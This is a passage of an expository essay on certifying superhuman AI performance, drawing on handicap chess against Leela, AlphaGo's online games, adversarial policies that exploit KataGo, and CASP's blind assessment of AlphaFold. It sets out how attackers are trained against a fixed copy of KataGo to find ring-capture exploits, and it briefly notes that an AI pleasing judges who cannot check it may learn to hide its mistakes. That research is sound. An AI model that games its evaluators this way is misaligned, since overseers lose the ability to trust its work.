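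A handicap brings the score closer to even. The engine starts without a knight, a rook or even its queen, and the testers look for how strong a player must be to score half the points against it. If the engine still wins, it must be much stronger than that opponent in a game without the handicap.

Progress in handicap play has been fast. In March 2024 the grandmaster David Navara beat Leela 7–3 when it started without a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) reports that Awonder Liang, whose rating was almost identical to Navara's, lost 9½–4½ that December to a version with a neural network trained for handicap play. In January 2025 Leela played a slower match against Benjamin, who had coached Deep Blue. The thread *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025) gives that result and, from the same week, the blitz (fast chess) games of Fabiano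 Caruana, then second in the world rankings. Hikaru Nakamura's results are in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* (Kaufman, 2025) and *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman).

| Human side | Leela's handicap | Human's starting time + seconds added per move | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joel Benjamin | Knight | 60 minutes + 30 | 3½–4½ |
| Fabiano Caruana | Knight | 3 minutes + 2 | 8½–½ |
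| Hikaru Nakamura | Knight | 3 minutes + 2 | 14–2 |
| Hikaru Nakamura | Rook | 3 minutes + 2 | 9½–4½ |
| 17 players in Jerusalem | Rook | 90 minutes + 30 | 22–9 |
| Jeffery Xiong | Queen for a knight | 3 minutes + 1 | 14–20 |

The most recent result is Xiong's, from March 2026. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who runs the handicap programs on his home computers, describes the challenge in Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026). He offered $300 to the first strong titled player to make a winning score over 30 consecutive games in which Leela started without its queen and the player started without a knight. Several grandmasters tried, and only Xiong succeeded.

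The Jerusalem event was a stricter test because the players met in person, which ruled out computer help, and could win prize money. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) gives the players' average rating as 2166. Leela scored 22 points from 31 games, a performance rating of 2321, or 155 points above that average, while playing blitz without a rook. Against the titled players alone it performed at 2417. Kaufman attributes the higher figure to Leela's assumption that its opponent is strong enough to score 50%, which often leads it to allow early draws that weaker players accept and stronger ones decline.

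Leela's results at a handicap depend heavily on the time control. At the same rook handicap, Leela performed at 2909 in blitz against members of the world's top 50, and Kaufman puts the overall gap between blitz and slow chess at about 600 points. He estimates that in slow chess a grandmaster rated about 2600 would be an even match for Leela playing without a knight. Blass (2025) wrote in October that Leela would still lose to the very best players under those conditions. The blitz results therefore don't show that Leela could give Caruana a knight in a slow game.

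There is also no fixed way to convert a rook handicap into Elo points, and handicap play is partly a separate skill. Lichess' *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* explains that Leela makes objectively poor moves when it is far behind because people are likely to answer them badly. Most of the scores come from the people who run the program, but anyone can replay the games on Lichess. The games are very strong evidence that Leela is superhuman at ordinary chess, though they are rather poor evidence of its exact lead over human players.

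### Sixty fast games of Go

AlphaGo played a large sample of games without any handicap. Between 29 December 2016 and 4 January 2017, it won 60 games on two Asian Go servers under the names Magister and Master, against opponents who included Ke Jie and most of the other leading professionals. DeepMind confirmed afterwards that the unidentified player was a new version of AlphaGo. The usual count leaves out one further game, which ended as a tie when Chen Yaoye lost his connection.

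If AlphaGo had a probability p of winning each game, its chance of winning all 60 was p⁶⁰. This falls below 5% unless p is at least

0.05^(1/60) = 0.951

so the results put its true winning rate against these opponents above about 95%, which corresponds to a lead of roughly 516 Elo points. The 4–1 win over Lee Sedol could not even exclude equal strength.

But most of the games allowed only 20 or 30 seconds a move, though Nie Weiping, who was 64, got a minute. If extra time helped Go players as much as Kaufman thinks it helps chess players against a rook handicap, it could wipe out a lead of 516 points. That comparison is crude, and 516 is a lower limit on AlphaGo's lead, but the online games alone certified AlphaGo only at fast Go. AlphaGo played only three games against Ke Jie in Wuzhen, but each player had three hours, so those games tested it at slower play.

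### Ranking champions with a weaker program

Once a machine plays better than every available expert, any human who judges its moves is weaker than the machine. Two computer scientists at the University of Ljubljana studied a similar problem with the roles reversed. They used a program to rank world chess champions, many of whom were stronger than the program.

In *Computers choose*, Guid and Bratko (2006) used a modified version of the program Crafty to analyse more than 37,000 positions from the title matches of fourteen champions. For each move, they subtracted Crafty's value for the move played from its value for its own preferred move, then averaged the differences. José Raúl Capablanca, champion in the 1920s, had the lowest average difference, but he also tended to reach simple positions, in which everyone makes fewer mistakes. When Guid and Bratko estimated how the champions would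 have done in equally complex positions, Kramnik came first.

Søren Riis, a computer scientist and former competitive player, thought the method measured only how closely a champion's style resembled Crafty's. Riis (2006), in *Computer analysis of world champions*, pointed out that if Crafty judged other programs, it would rank itself first and would tend to rank stronger programs in reverse order of strength. He also gave examples of brilliant moves that Crafty marked as errors. One was a crushing bishop move that Kasparov played against Nigel Short in 2001, which Crafty scored more than two pawns below its own choice and left out of its twenty best moves. Riis doubted that even a much stronger program would solve the problem, because in a drawn position many moves are equally good in theory, and the best practical choice depends on what will trouble the opponent.

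Other readers objected that Crafty was weaker than the players it was judging. Guid and Bratko answered them with a simple model, in a letter sent independently of Riis's review. Suppose each position has one best move and n inferior ones, a player finds the best move with probability p, and the judge finds it with probability c. The judge will give credit when both find the best move, or when both make the same mistake. If their mistakes are independent and spread evenly over the inferior moves, the player's measured accuracy is

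p′ = pc + (1 − p)(1 − c)/n

With ten inferior moves and a judge who is right 70% of the time, players whose true accuracies are 90%, 80% and 70% get scores of 63.3%, 56.6% and 49.9%. All three scores are below the true accuracies, but the order is correct, and the third player gains no advantage from being as strong as the judge.

In this model the order is right whenever c is greater than 1/(n + 1), so the judge only has to do better than choosing at random. A weaker judge needs more evidence, because the differences between players shrink. A judge who was right 30% of the time would need about seven times as many positions as the 70% judge to separate the first two players equally reliably.

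This depends on the mistakes being independent, and Riis's examples suggest that they sometimes are not. In a hypothetical test of 100 positions, 20 are too deep for the judge, who picks an attractive but wrong move in each. One player finds the best move in 72 of the 80 ordinary positions and 18 of the deep ones. Another does equally well in the ordinary positions but picks the same wrong move as the judge in all 20 deep ones. The first player is right 90 times and the second 72 times, yet the judge gives the first at most 74 points and the second 92. Adding more positions of the same kind would only make the wrong ranking look more certain.

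Guid, Perez and Bratko (2008) found that a stronger program, a deeper search or more positions would be unlikely to change the order of champions whose scores differed significantly. Guid and Bratko later repeated the analysis with stronger engines, including Rybka 3, and got similar rankings. This is good evidence against the claim that the original list only measured how closely the champions' play resembled Crafty's. It is weaker evidence against Riis's point about drawn positions, because the stronger engines also scored moves without considering who the opponent was.

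A weaker judge can therefore rank stronger players when it is right more often than chance, has many decisions to examine, compares players on positions of similar difficulty, and is no more likely to share one player's mistakes than another's. It also helps if the players are not trying to please the judge. The champions Crafty assessed were not, but an AI system trained to win the approval of people who cannot check its answers may learn to make the mistakes they are least likely to notice.

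## Programs built to find weaknesses in superhuman Go players

By 2022 hardly anyone doubted that the best Go programs were much stronger than any human. KataGo, the strongest one available to the public, combines a neural network with search and, like AlphaZero, learned by playing against itself. Its reputation didn't come from a match against a champion. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) estimated its strength through a chain of comparisons. ELF OpenGo had won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals, KataGo was stronger than ELF OpenGo, and games between versions of KataGo showed how much it gained from extra search. Without search, KataGo played like a weak professional. When it examined about 512 positions before each move, its estimated rating was 4500, more than 600 points above the highest-rated human.

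This chain depends on an assumption built into Elo ratings that if A usually beats B, and B usually beats C, then A should beat C even more often. Wang and colleagues trained a program that violated this assumption by beating KataGo nearly every time while losing to beginners.

### Training the attacker

The attacker, or "adversarial policy", began as a randomly initialised network and played about a million games against fixed copies of KataGo, learning only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers could run that network on any position but did not use its weights. Anyone with a copy of a program has at least this much access. Because a random player would lose every game to a strong opponent, the attacker started against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved to a stronger one whenever its win rate passed a threshold.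 Training the attacker took 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

An earlier attacking program had won in a way that many Go players would not count as winning. When both sides pass to end a game, human players agree which stones are doomed and remove them, but the computer rules in these games score the board as it stands. The attacker secured one corner and left a few hopeless stones in KataGo's much larger area. KataGo passed, the attacker passed too, and KataGo got no points for the area containing those stones. Some people suggested that KataGo was only passing as a polite human would in a won game. Wang and colleagues replied that KataGo had trained under these rules and that they had switched off its settings for human-style play. Their reply answers the complaint about rules well, but the attack was still weak evidence about superhuman play, because it failed once KataGo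 examined as few as 32 positions a move.

The researchers then barred KataGo from passing too early, and the first attacker lost all 1,000 games against the modified program. They trained a second attacker against this version. It wins by capturing stones, so the scoring dispute doesn't affect it, and it also beats the original KataGo without the passing restriction:

| Positions KataGo examined per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
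|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The 95% confidence interval for the last figure runs from 58% to 83%, so even there the attacker probably had a better than even chance of winning. The attacker examined only 600 positions per move.

The attacker plays poorly against people, though by the Elo formula its 97.3% score against KataGo would make it about 620 points stronger than KataGo and by far the best Go player in history. Tony Wang, a novice, beat it by 36.5 points playing black and by 65.5 playing white. It also played more than 2,300 games on a public Go server, where it settled at about 17 kyu, a novice's rank. It was at some disadvantage in these games because it predicted people's moves as if they were KataGo's, though the researchers doubt that a better model of its opponents would have helped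 much.

### The ring

Stones of one colour connected along the lines of the board form a group, and a player captures a group by occupying every empty point next to it. A simplified position shows how the second attacker uses this rule. On an 11-by-11 board, 16 white stones form a closed square ring around a three-by-three space. Black has stones on eight of the nine points inside, all but the centre, and on 18 of the 20 points that touch the ring from outside. It is White's turn, and White should play in the centre, which captures the eight black stones and gives the ring enough room to survive. If White plays elsewhere twice, Black fills the last two outside points and captures all 16 white stones.

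Most people who have played for a few months would see the danger, but KataGo often rates such a ring as very safe. David Wu, KataGo's creator, suspects that information travels around the ring inside the network, which has no way to detect when it has returned to stones already covered, and so counts the same empty points repeatedly.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues found good evidence that the ring itself causes the error. Their own Go program estimated White's chance of winning at 79.9% in an 11-by-11 position that Black was winning. When they swapped one stone to break the ring, the estimate fell to 1.7%. The program needed about four times as much search to judge the unbroken ring correctly.

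In a full game the trap takes much longer to set. In one game that Wang and colleagues describe, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 90% before move 10. At move 20 the attacker started a small group that looked dead, and KataGo surrounded it. From move 74 the attacker slowly surrounded KataGo's surrounding stones. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved them with a simple move. In games like this, its estimate often stays above 99% until one move before the capture.

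### A person learns the method

Kellin Pelrine, a member of the research team, studied the attacker's games and then used its method himself, without computer help during play. Vice's *A Human Amateur Beat a Top Go-Playing AI Using a Simple Trick* describes him as one level below the top amateur ranking. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on the server, a version of KataGo run by someone outside the team. He also won after giving it a nine-stone head start, which would let a human professional beat practically anyone.

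Pelrine's wins show that he was better at beating this particular program, but nobody believes that he is better at Go than KataGo. An equal player would win at least 14 games out of 15 about once in 2,048 attempts, so his record is far stronger statistical evidence than AlphaGo's 4–1 win over Lee Sedol. By the usual logic of handicap games, the nine-stone win would suggest that he was stronger still. These results would support a broader conclusion only if the games were a fair sample of how KataGo plays.

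Pelrine's wins also show that the attack doesn't require special access, since he couldn't query the program's network during the games. Without further training, the attacking program won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero, another leading program, and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. People using the ring method have since beaten both, as well as FineArt and Sai.

### More search and rare positions

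KataGo avoids the trap more often when it searches more positions per move, as the attacker's falling win rates show. Wang and colleagues took ten games that KataGo had lost while examining 1,600 positions a move and went back to the last position in each from which it could still have won. When KataGo examined 500,000 positions there, it found a winning move in eight of the ten games.

But the attacker had also learned to set traps that KataGo could avoid only by looking further ahead. Against KataGo at its higher search setting, the capture came on average 8.4 moves after the last chance to escape, compared with 6.4 at the lower one. Given five positions from games it had lost while examining a million positions a move, KataGo still chose a losing move in all five when allowed to examine a billion. More search is a useful partial defence, but examining ten million positions a move takes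 over an hour on a good home computer.

Another objection is that these rings are rare. In a comment on the blog post *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, KataGo's developer estimated that large, vulnerable rings occur naturally in fewer than one game in a thousand, and argued that devoting network capacity to something so rare brings little benefit. If a program lost every such game against an equal opponent, its rating would fall by less than one Elo point, so ordinary results would almost never reveal the weakness.

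Rings are rare in ordinary games, so someone who uses KataGo to review club games can mostly ignore the problem. But an opponent who wants a ring on the board can reliably create one with a simple strategy, as *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023) points out.

### Attempts at repair

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began using positions with dangerous rings of stones to start a small share of its practice games, at first 0.08%. Within months, the original attacker had almost stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47% of its games against the May 2023 version of KataGo when KataGo searched 4,096 positions a move.

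Tseng and colleagues kept attacking later versions of KataGo and tested two other repairs. In the first, which ran for nine rounds, a copy of KataGo trained against the latest attacker, and a new attacker then trained against that copy. The second was a new Go program that used a different type of neural network, a vision transformer, to test whether KataGo's design caused the weakness. The table gives the results of one attacker trained against each program, at two search settings.

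| Program | Win rate at 4,096 positions | Win rate at 65,536 positions | Attacker's training cost as a share of the program's |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 75% | 56% | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 59% | 42% | 26% |
| Vision transformer | – | 78% | 467% |

The two dated versions faced different attackers, so the higher figures for May 2024 don't mean that KataGo had become easier to beat. The last row is weaker evidence than the others about how much training an attack needs, because the attacker had far more training than the program it beat. But it does show that changing the type of network was not enough to prevent such attacks. The transformer program was also strong enough to win two of three games against professionals.

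Each repair worked well against the attack it was designed for. After the developer added positions from the attacker that had beaten the December 2023 version, that attacker's win rate at 4,096 positions fell from 65% to 3%. But the program still had trouble with new variations, which it had to learn more or less separately. A person would see the rings in all nine rounds as the same trick, and someone who could stop one could almost certainly stop the rest.

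Training against rings also did not prevent other kinds of mistake. One new attacker got the December 2023 KataGo to needlessly give away two stones in a place where the rule against repeating a position prevented it from recapturing. This "gift" attack won 91% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions a move, a superhuman setting, but was much less effective when KataGo searched more.

The repairs did make attacks harder. A new attacker that had not been part of the nine rounds won 81% of its games against the final program when that program searched 512 positions a move, but only 4% when it searched 4,096. Pelrine needed more than 20 attempts to copy one of the newer ring attacks by hand, though he managed another on his third try. Wang and colleagues thought it plausible that much more training of this kind could eventually make KataGo too hard to exploit. KataGo's developers were still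 training new networks in May 2026, so attacks on versions from 2024 cannot show how vulnerable the current ones are.

### Average strength and worst-case strength

The blog post about Pelrine's method was first titled *Go has been un-solved*. After a reader complained that "solved" is a technical term for games in which perfect play is known, its author changed the title to say that there were probably no superhuman Go programs. That goes too far, because KataGo would still beat any professional at ordinary Go. Wu told Scientific American that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases", which fits the evidence much better.

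The earlier tests correctly measured average strength, but they did not include an opponent who could practise against a fixed copy of the program until they found a way to beat it. Neither Lee Sedol nor the professionals who lost to AlphaGo online had that chance. DeepMind never released AlphaGo, so outsiders can't check whether it had the same weakness, but several programs built on similar principles did.

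Nobody has played a million games against a human champion who couldn't learn from them, so this standard may seem unfair to programs. Tseng and colleagues propose a test that avoids the problem. A program fails if a person of ordinary skill, taking over from it at moments chosen by an all-knowing observer, would consistently and deliberately get a much better result. None of the repaired programs passed, because an amateur can defend against these attacks almost every time.

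Failing to find an attack is much weaker evidence than finding one. Tseng and colleagues measure a program's resistance partly by the least computing power needed to train an attacker that beats it. A successful attack shows that this minimum is no higher than the amount the attacker used, but an unsuccessful one may only mean that the attacker was poor. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) gives an example from models that generate moves in a board game. An attacker that steered them directly towards illegal moves was usually the strongest by a wide margin, while another published method did about as well as random play. A model tested only against the weaker method could have looked far more reliable than it was. Anyone certifying worst-case strength therefore has to report who searched for failures, what access they had and how much computing power they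 used.

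## Blind prediction with independent assessors: protein structure

Anyone who knows the rules of Go can tell who has won a game, but checking a prediction about nature takes a measurement, which may be slow to obtain and may itself be wrong. A protein is a chain of amino acids that usually folds into a particular three-dimensional shape, and this shape largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can read a protein's sequence, the order of its amino acids, fairly easily, but measuring its shape sometimes takes years. Testing a program that predicts shapes from sequences requires measured shapes that the programmers have not seen.

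The Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP) has run blind tests every two years since 1994. DeepMind entered its program AlphaFold 2 in the 2020 round, CASP14, and the organisers judged its predictions about as accurate as laboratory structures for roughly two-thirds of the targets. The organisers were comparing the program with laboratory measurement, not with human predictors. AlphaFold 2 also beat every other group, but those groups relied on programs too, so their scores are not a human baseline.

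### A round from start to finish

A round depends on laboratories that have almost finished measuring a structure, or have finished but not published it. They mainly use X-ray crystallography, which locates atoms from the way a crystal scatters X-rays; cryo-electron microscopy, which combines many images of frozen molecules; and nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), which shows which atoms lie close together in a dissolved protein. According to *Target highlights in CASP14* (Alexander, Lepore and colleagues, 2021), 39 laboratory groups offered 65 proteins and complexes (several molecules bound together) for the 2020 round. The organisers released all the sequences but later cancelled eight targets because the laboratories had not solved the structures in time.

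Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2021) report in *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* that research groups usually had three weeks to return their predicted structures, or models. Automatic servers, which work without human help, had 72 hours. In all, 97 groups submitted more than 67,000 predictions. Independent assessors then compared the models with the measured structures, knowing the entrants only by number. CASP's rules (2020) bar assessors from competing in the category they judge and bar entrants from contacting assessors directly. After the assessment, CASP publishes every model and score. Entrants who want to speak at the closing conference must submit a description of their method.

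The entrants don't choose the proteins or assess the predictions, unlike a company that tests its own system. But the procedure relies on dozens of laboratories to keep their results secret. The targets are also not a random sample of proteins, because each must be one that a laboratory has chosen to study and can measure the shape of. Many proteins, or parts of them, have no fixed shape to measure.

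### How GDT_TS works

The assessors lay a model over the measured structure and check how closely the two backbones match, using one carbon atom from each amino acid. The main score, GDT_TS, is

GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

where P₁ is the percentage of these atoms that lie within 1 ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre) of their measured positions, and the other three terms use distances of 2, 4 and 8 ångströms. Suppose a protein has 200 amino acids, and a model places 140 of them within 1 ångström, 170 within 2, 190 within 4 and all 200 within 8. The percentages are 70, 85, 95 and 100, and their mean is 87.5.

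An atom that is 9 ångströms out of place lowers the score no more than one that is 90 out, so one badly placed tail can't ruin the score of an otherwise good model. It could if the assessors averaged the squared distances. Kryshtafovych and colleagues say that a model scoring above 50 usually has the right overall fold. A score of 90 corresponds to a typical error of about 1.5 ångströms, and 80 to about 2.5.

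GDT_TS ignores any error smaller than 1 ångström, so a model with every atom 0.9 ångströms out of place would get the maximum score of 100. The measure also ignores the side chains, the parts of each amino acid that stick out from the backbone and often do the protein's chemical work.

### AlphaFold 2's results

The assessors divided the 2020 targets into 96 evaluation units, most of them single domains, which are parts of a protein that fold compactly on their own. *Applying and improving AlphaFold at CASP14* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021), DeepMind's account of the round, counts 92 domains and gives AlphaFold 2's median score as 92.4. AlphaFold 2 scored above 90 on 58 domains and above 70 on 87. Other groups outscored it on only four targets.

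The official ranking uses z-scores, which show how many standard deviations a group's result is above or below the average for that target. AlphaFold 2's z-scores added up to 244.0, against 90.8 for the next group. Over 92 domains, AlphaFold 2 averaged about 2.7 standard deviations above the mean and the runner-up about 1.0. Like the ratings on a list of chess engines, z-scores only compare the entrants with each other. A group could win by the same margin in a year when every model was poor, so the claim about laboratory accuracy depends on GDT_TS.

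The improvement was largest on proteins with no known relatives to use as templates. The best models of the hardest targets scored a little above 60 in 2018 and about 85 in 2020. On easy targets, other groups were already close to the best. Alexander and colleagues list a small bacterial protein on which the best model scored 98 and the runner-up 96, and a DNA-binding domain on which the scores were 96 and 61.

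Ninety-two domains are a far larger sample than five games of Go, but still not a huge one. AlphaFold 2 scored above 90 on 58 of them, which gives a 95% confidence interval (by the Wilson formula) of 53% to 72% for its success rate on similar domains. The true range is somewhat wider, because several domains came from the same protein and their scores were probably related, but even the lower end would have been a remarkable result.

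An episode earlier that year shows that CASP might have missed AlphaFold's advantage without measured structures. Entrants modelled ten proteins from the new coronavirus whose structures were unknown, then used many accuracy-estimating programs to pick out the best models. The programs disagreed badly. After laboratories solved two of the structures, AlphaFold's models proved by far the most accurate, but only one program had ranked an AlphaFold model first, and only for one of the proteins. Kryshtafovych and colleagues suggest that programs that look for agreement between models failed because the best models were so unlike the rest.

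### Why 90 counted as laboratory accuracy

No measured structure is exact, so even a perfect model would be unlikely to score 100. The organisers put the practical limit at about 90. When they plotted the best scores from earlier rounds against target difficulty, each round's trend line reached roughly 90 for the easiest targets, where predictors could copy most of the structure from a closely related protein. They took this to be about as much agreement as measurement error would allow.

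This estimate is reasonable but indirect. The earlier lines could also have stopped near 90 because the prediction methods shared some weakness. The 2020 results suggest that this was part of the reason, since the new line began at about 95. Comparing separate measurements of the same protein, made by different laboratories or from different crystals, would show the limit more directly.

The limit also varies between proteins. The best models agreed more closely with sharp X-ray structures than with blurrier ones or those from cryo-electron microscopy. About 90% of the easiest targets came from the sharper X-ray data, while most of the hardest came from less precise measurements. It is therefore difficult to say how much of the drop in scores, from 95 on easy targets to 85 on hard ones, is due to AlphaFold's error and how much to experimental error.

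Within days of the announcement, the crystallographer John Helliwell raised a related objection in *DeepMind and CASP14*. He argued that scientists needed to check the claim case by case and atom by atom, because what a protein does depends on its detailed structure and not just on its fold. Some of the 2020 models are accurate at that level. In AlphaFold's model of the coronavirus protein ORF8, for example, the side chains closely match the measured ones. But Helliwell was right that a GDT_TS above 90 can't establish such accuracy on its own. It supports the narrower claim that the backbone is about as close to the measured one as anybody could expect.

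### When the prediction may be better than the measurement

In most earlier rounds, assessors could safely assume that a mismatch between a prediction and the reference structure was the predictor's mistake. In 2020, some mismatches seem to have come from errors in the reference structures.

In a crystal, copies of a protein pack against one another, and the contact can bend a loop out of its natural position. The entrants predict the protein on its own, without knowing how it packs. Daniel Rigden, one of the assessors, examined seven targets whose best models differed from the crystal structure only in small regions. Of the 105 amino acids in those regions, 64 were close to a neighbouring molecule. Kryshtafovych and colleagues conclude that the models are probably closer than the crystal structures to the shape these regions have in a living cell. That is plausible, but they do not say what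 share of amino acids elsewhere in the same proteins were equally close to a neighbouring molecule, so it's hard to know how unusual 64 out of 105 is.

The clearest case is T1029, a protein whose structure a laboratory had worked out from NMR data. The best model scored only 47 against that structure. In *Assessment of Prediction Methods for Protein Structures Determined by NMR in CASP14*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) went back to the NMR data and found that AlphaFold's model fitted them better than the laboratory's structure did. They then used an AlphaFold model to guide a new analysis of the data. Jumper and colleagues report that the revised structure scores 89 against the model DeepMind had submitted.

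The 89 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the prediction was compared with a structure it had helped to produce. The fit to the original data is much stronger evidence, because the laboratory collected those data without AlphaFold's help. Doctors also work with imperfect reference standards, but structural biologists can often check both the prediction and the official answer against the raw measurements.

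When a prediction scores poorly on an NMR target, it and the published structure could still both be right. Another of these proteins, T1027, moves a great deal in solution, and AlphaFold may have predicted one of its less common shapes. Comparing the prediction with a single structure could then count a correct shape as an error.

### The protein that nobody had solved

In a popular account of CASP14, the organisers worried that DeepMind had cheated until the assessor Andrei Lupas set it a special test. The people involved confirm most of this. *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, 2021) describes an online meeting of organisers and assessors in August 2020, where another assessor, Nick Grishin, said that either group 427 was close to solving the folding problem "or they cheated somehow". The assessors did not yet know that group 427 was DeepMind.

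Lupas's group replied that it had X-ray data from a protein whose structure it had tried for about ten years to work out, without success. The protein is a receptor from a heat-loving microbe, and the laboratory was using it to study how signals cross a cell membrane (Lupas 2020, *Archaeal Transmembrane Receptor Af1503*). The protein became target T1100, and other groups also submitted models of it.

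Using an unsolved structure prevented leaks, because nobody yet had the answer. The X-ray data could also reveal a bad model. A detector records the brightness of each scattered beam but not its phase (the point in the wave's cycle at which it arrives), and a crystallographer needs both to calculate the structure. One solution, molecular replacement, is to take approximate phases from a model of the protein and see whether they lead to a structure that explains the data. This typically works only if the model is within about 1.5 ångströms of the true structure. With AlphaFold's model, Lupas's team solved the structure in about half an hour. The model scored around 80 against the finished structure, and the next best groups' models scored around 55.

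One protein could not prove that every other result was honest, but a leak would have been a poor explanation for those results when the program could also do this. Henning Tidow's laboratory in Hamburg had a similar case. It had failed to solve a bacterial membrane protein using models from several automatic servers, and succeeded with DeepMind's. In *Crystal structure of the inner membrane reductase FoxB*, Tidow (2020) told the conference, "I have no idea how this model was produced".

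*AlphaFold two years on*, a review by Google DeepMind staff, describes a later and much larger test by Terwilliger and colleagues on 215 recently published crystal structures. The original laboratories had used extra experiments to obtain the phases, which suggests that molecular replacement with older models had failed. Molecular replacement with AlphaFold's predictions succeeded for 208 of the structures. This is strong evidence that AlphaFold's results at CASP14 were not due to a favourable choice of proteins.

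### Whether the problem was "solved"

In Nature's *'It will change everything'*, CASP co-founder John Moult said that "in some sense the problem is solved". Kryshtafovych and colleagues are more specific in the official overview, writing that CASP14 showed the problem to be solved "at least for single, ordered, proteins". Much of the argument that followed was about how much that qualification leaves out.

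Most proteins work together with other molecules, and in 2020 predictions of these complexes were much less accurate than predictions of single proteins. One target was a protein from the virus that causes chickenpox, with a human antibody attached. No group put the antibody in the right place. The best models still got respectable overall scores, because the viral protein is far larger than the antibody and was modelled well. A biologist would have learned little from those models about how the antibody blocks the virus.

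Proteins also change shape. T1024, for example, is a transporter that carries molecules across a membrane by opening to one side and then the other. DeepMind's team could not tell from the sequence which position the laboratory had captured, so they submitted both. Their third model was the best match from any group. Their first showed the transporter open to the inside, and GDT_TS penalised it for differing from the laboratory's structure, although later experimental evidence suggests that this position is also real. Quanta Magazine's *How AI Revolutionized Protein Science, but Didn’t End It* (2024) reported that such programs still could not simulate how proteins change over time or model them inside cells.

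Other critics argued that predicting the final shape was only part of the problem. AlphaFold compares the target with related sequences from other organisms, which a real protein does not need in order to fold. Kryshtafovych and colleagues reply that on the hardest 2020 targets, accuracy did not depend on how many related sequences were available. In DeepMind's larger tests, accuracy did drop when there were fewer than about 30, although some predictions were still very accurate with only one sequence.

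Critics also wanted an explanation of how the chain reaches its final shape. In the late 1960s Cyrus Levinthal argued that a protein has far too many possible shapes to find the right one by random search, and so must follow a specific pathway. Many scientists then thought that a solution would have to include the pathway. Kryshtafovych and colleagues call the argument fallacious, because a protein loses energy as it folds, which guides it towards its final shape. They add that chemists have designed many new proteins that fold properly without designing a pathway for any of them.

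They make a good case that predicting the shape doesn't require knowing the pathway. But this doesn't address the critics' interest in the process, and the overview contains evidence that AlphaFold does not simulate the physics in the usual sense. AlphaFold accurately modelled the zinc-binding parts of two proteins, although the calculation contained no zinc. CASP tests only the final shape, so it can certify a prediction as accurate even if no one understands how the program made it or how the protein folds.

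DeepMind entered the category that allows human intervention, and its staff adjusted the method by hand for a few difficult targets. One was a very large enzyme, an RNA polymerase, that the organisers had split into nine parts. The automated system averaged 67.4 on the separate parts, and the models the team submitted averaged 85.4. Over the whole round, however, Jumper and colleagues found that manual work on three targets had raised the average score by only 1.14 points. When the team reran the targets after the event with the automated system as it stood at the end of the round, the advantage of the manual work fell to 0.01 points. That comparison was not blind, because the team had improved the system while working on the same targets. But the 1.14-point gain is small enough to show that human help had little to do with AlphaFold's lead.

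DeepMind's conference presentation did not describe the method in as much detail as CASP expects. The company published a full account and much of the code the following year. By then David Baker's academic group had reported similar accuracy with its own program. The delay annoyed many scientists, but it did not weaken the evidence that the predictions were accurate, because the assessors could score them without knowing how DeepMind had made them.

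In a separate study, Terwilliger and colleagues compared predictions directly with X-ray data. Many matched closely, but some that AlphaFold had marked as highly confident were wrong in places. They recommended treating a prediction as a very useful hypothesis and confirming the important details by experiment. This is consistent with the CASP results, because a median of 92.4 is strong evidence of the program's overall accuracy but much weaker evidence that a particular loop in one protein is in the right place.

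### The rounds since 2020

By the 2024 round, CASP16, predictions of single proteins had almost stopped improving. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2026), in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, think that for most proteins the models now agree with experiment as closely as experimental error allows. The assessors' report, *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment*, found that for every target, at least one group predicted the fold correctly. An automatic server had the best results of any entrant, although groups with human input had done better for much of CASP's history.

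The plateau could mean that the test had reached its ceiling, or that the methods had stalled, since most of the successful entrants built on some version of AlphaFold. A ceiling better explains the results for single proteins, because poor models kept getting rarer while the quality of the best ones stayed the same. However, large proteins still seem to cause real difficulty, since 18 of the 21 evaluation units on which the best model scored below 90 came from proteins of at least 500 amino acids.

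The same round gave much worse results for other kinds of target:

| Type of target in 2024 | Result |
|---|---|
| Single proteins | Probably at the limit of measurement for most |
| Protein complexes | Much better than in 2020, but still short of experiment |
| Small molecules bound to proteins | About half of AlphaFold 3's models accurate enough to be useful to a chemist |
| RNA | Almost all models poor unless a related structure was known |
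| Molecules with several shapes | One accurate model of a previously unknown shape among ten targets |

Complexes involving antibodies were among the hardest. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* reports that more than 30% of the complexes were highly challenging, and that each group got only about a quarter of those right. On targets made of RNA, a chain molecule related to DNA, the newer AI methods did no better than traditional ones. Laboratories have published far fewer RNA structures than protein structures, so the programs have much less training data. A method certified on one kind of molecule may therefore not work on another.

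CASP had relied on a grant from the US National Institutes of Health, and it nearly ran out of money when it faced a funding gap in 2025. boboviz (2025), a forum user quoting the news site STAT, relates that Google DeepMind, a past winner, agreed to make a one-time gift of an undisclosed amount that would support CASP for about 12 months. The gift came too late to affect the 2020 result, and a donor would find it hard to influence the scores, because anyone can recalculate them from the published models and structures. A donor could more easily influence the choice of categories and targets. John Jumper, who led AlphaFold's development, is also one of seven members of the scientific advisory board for the 2026 round, CASP17.

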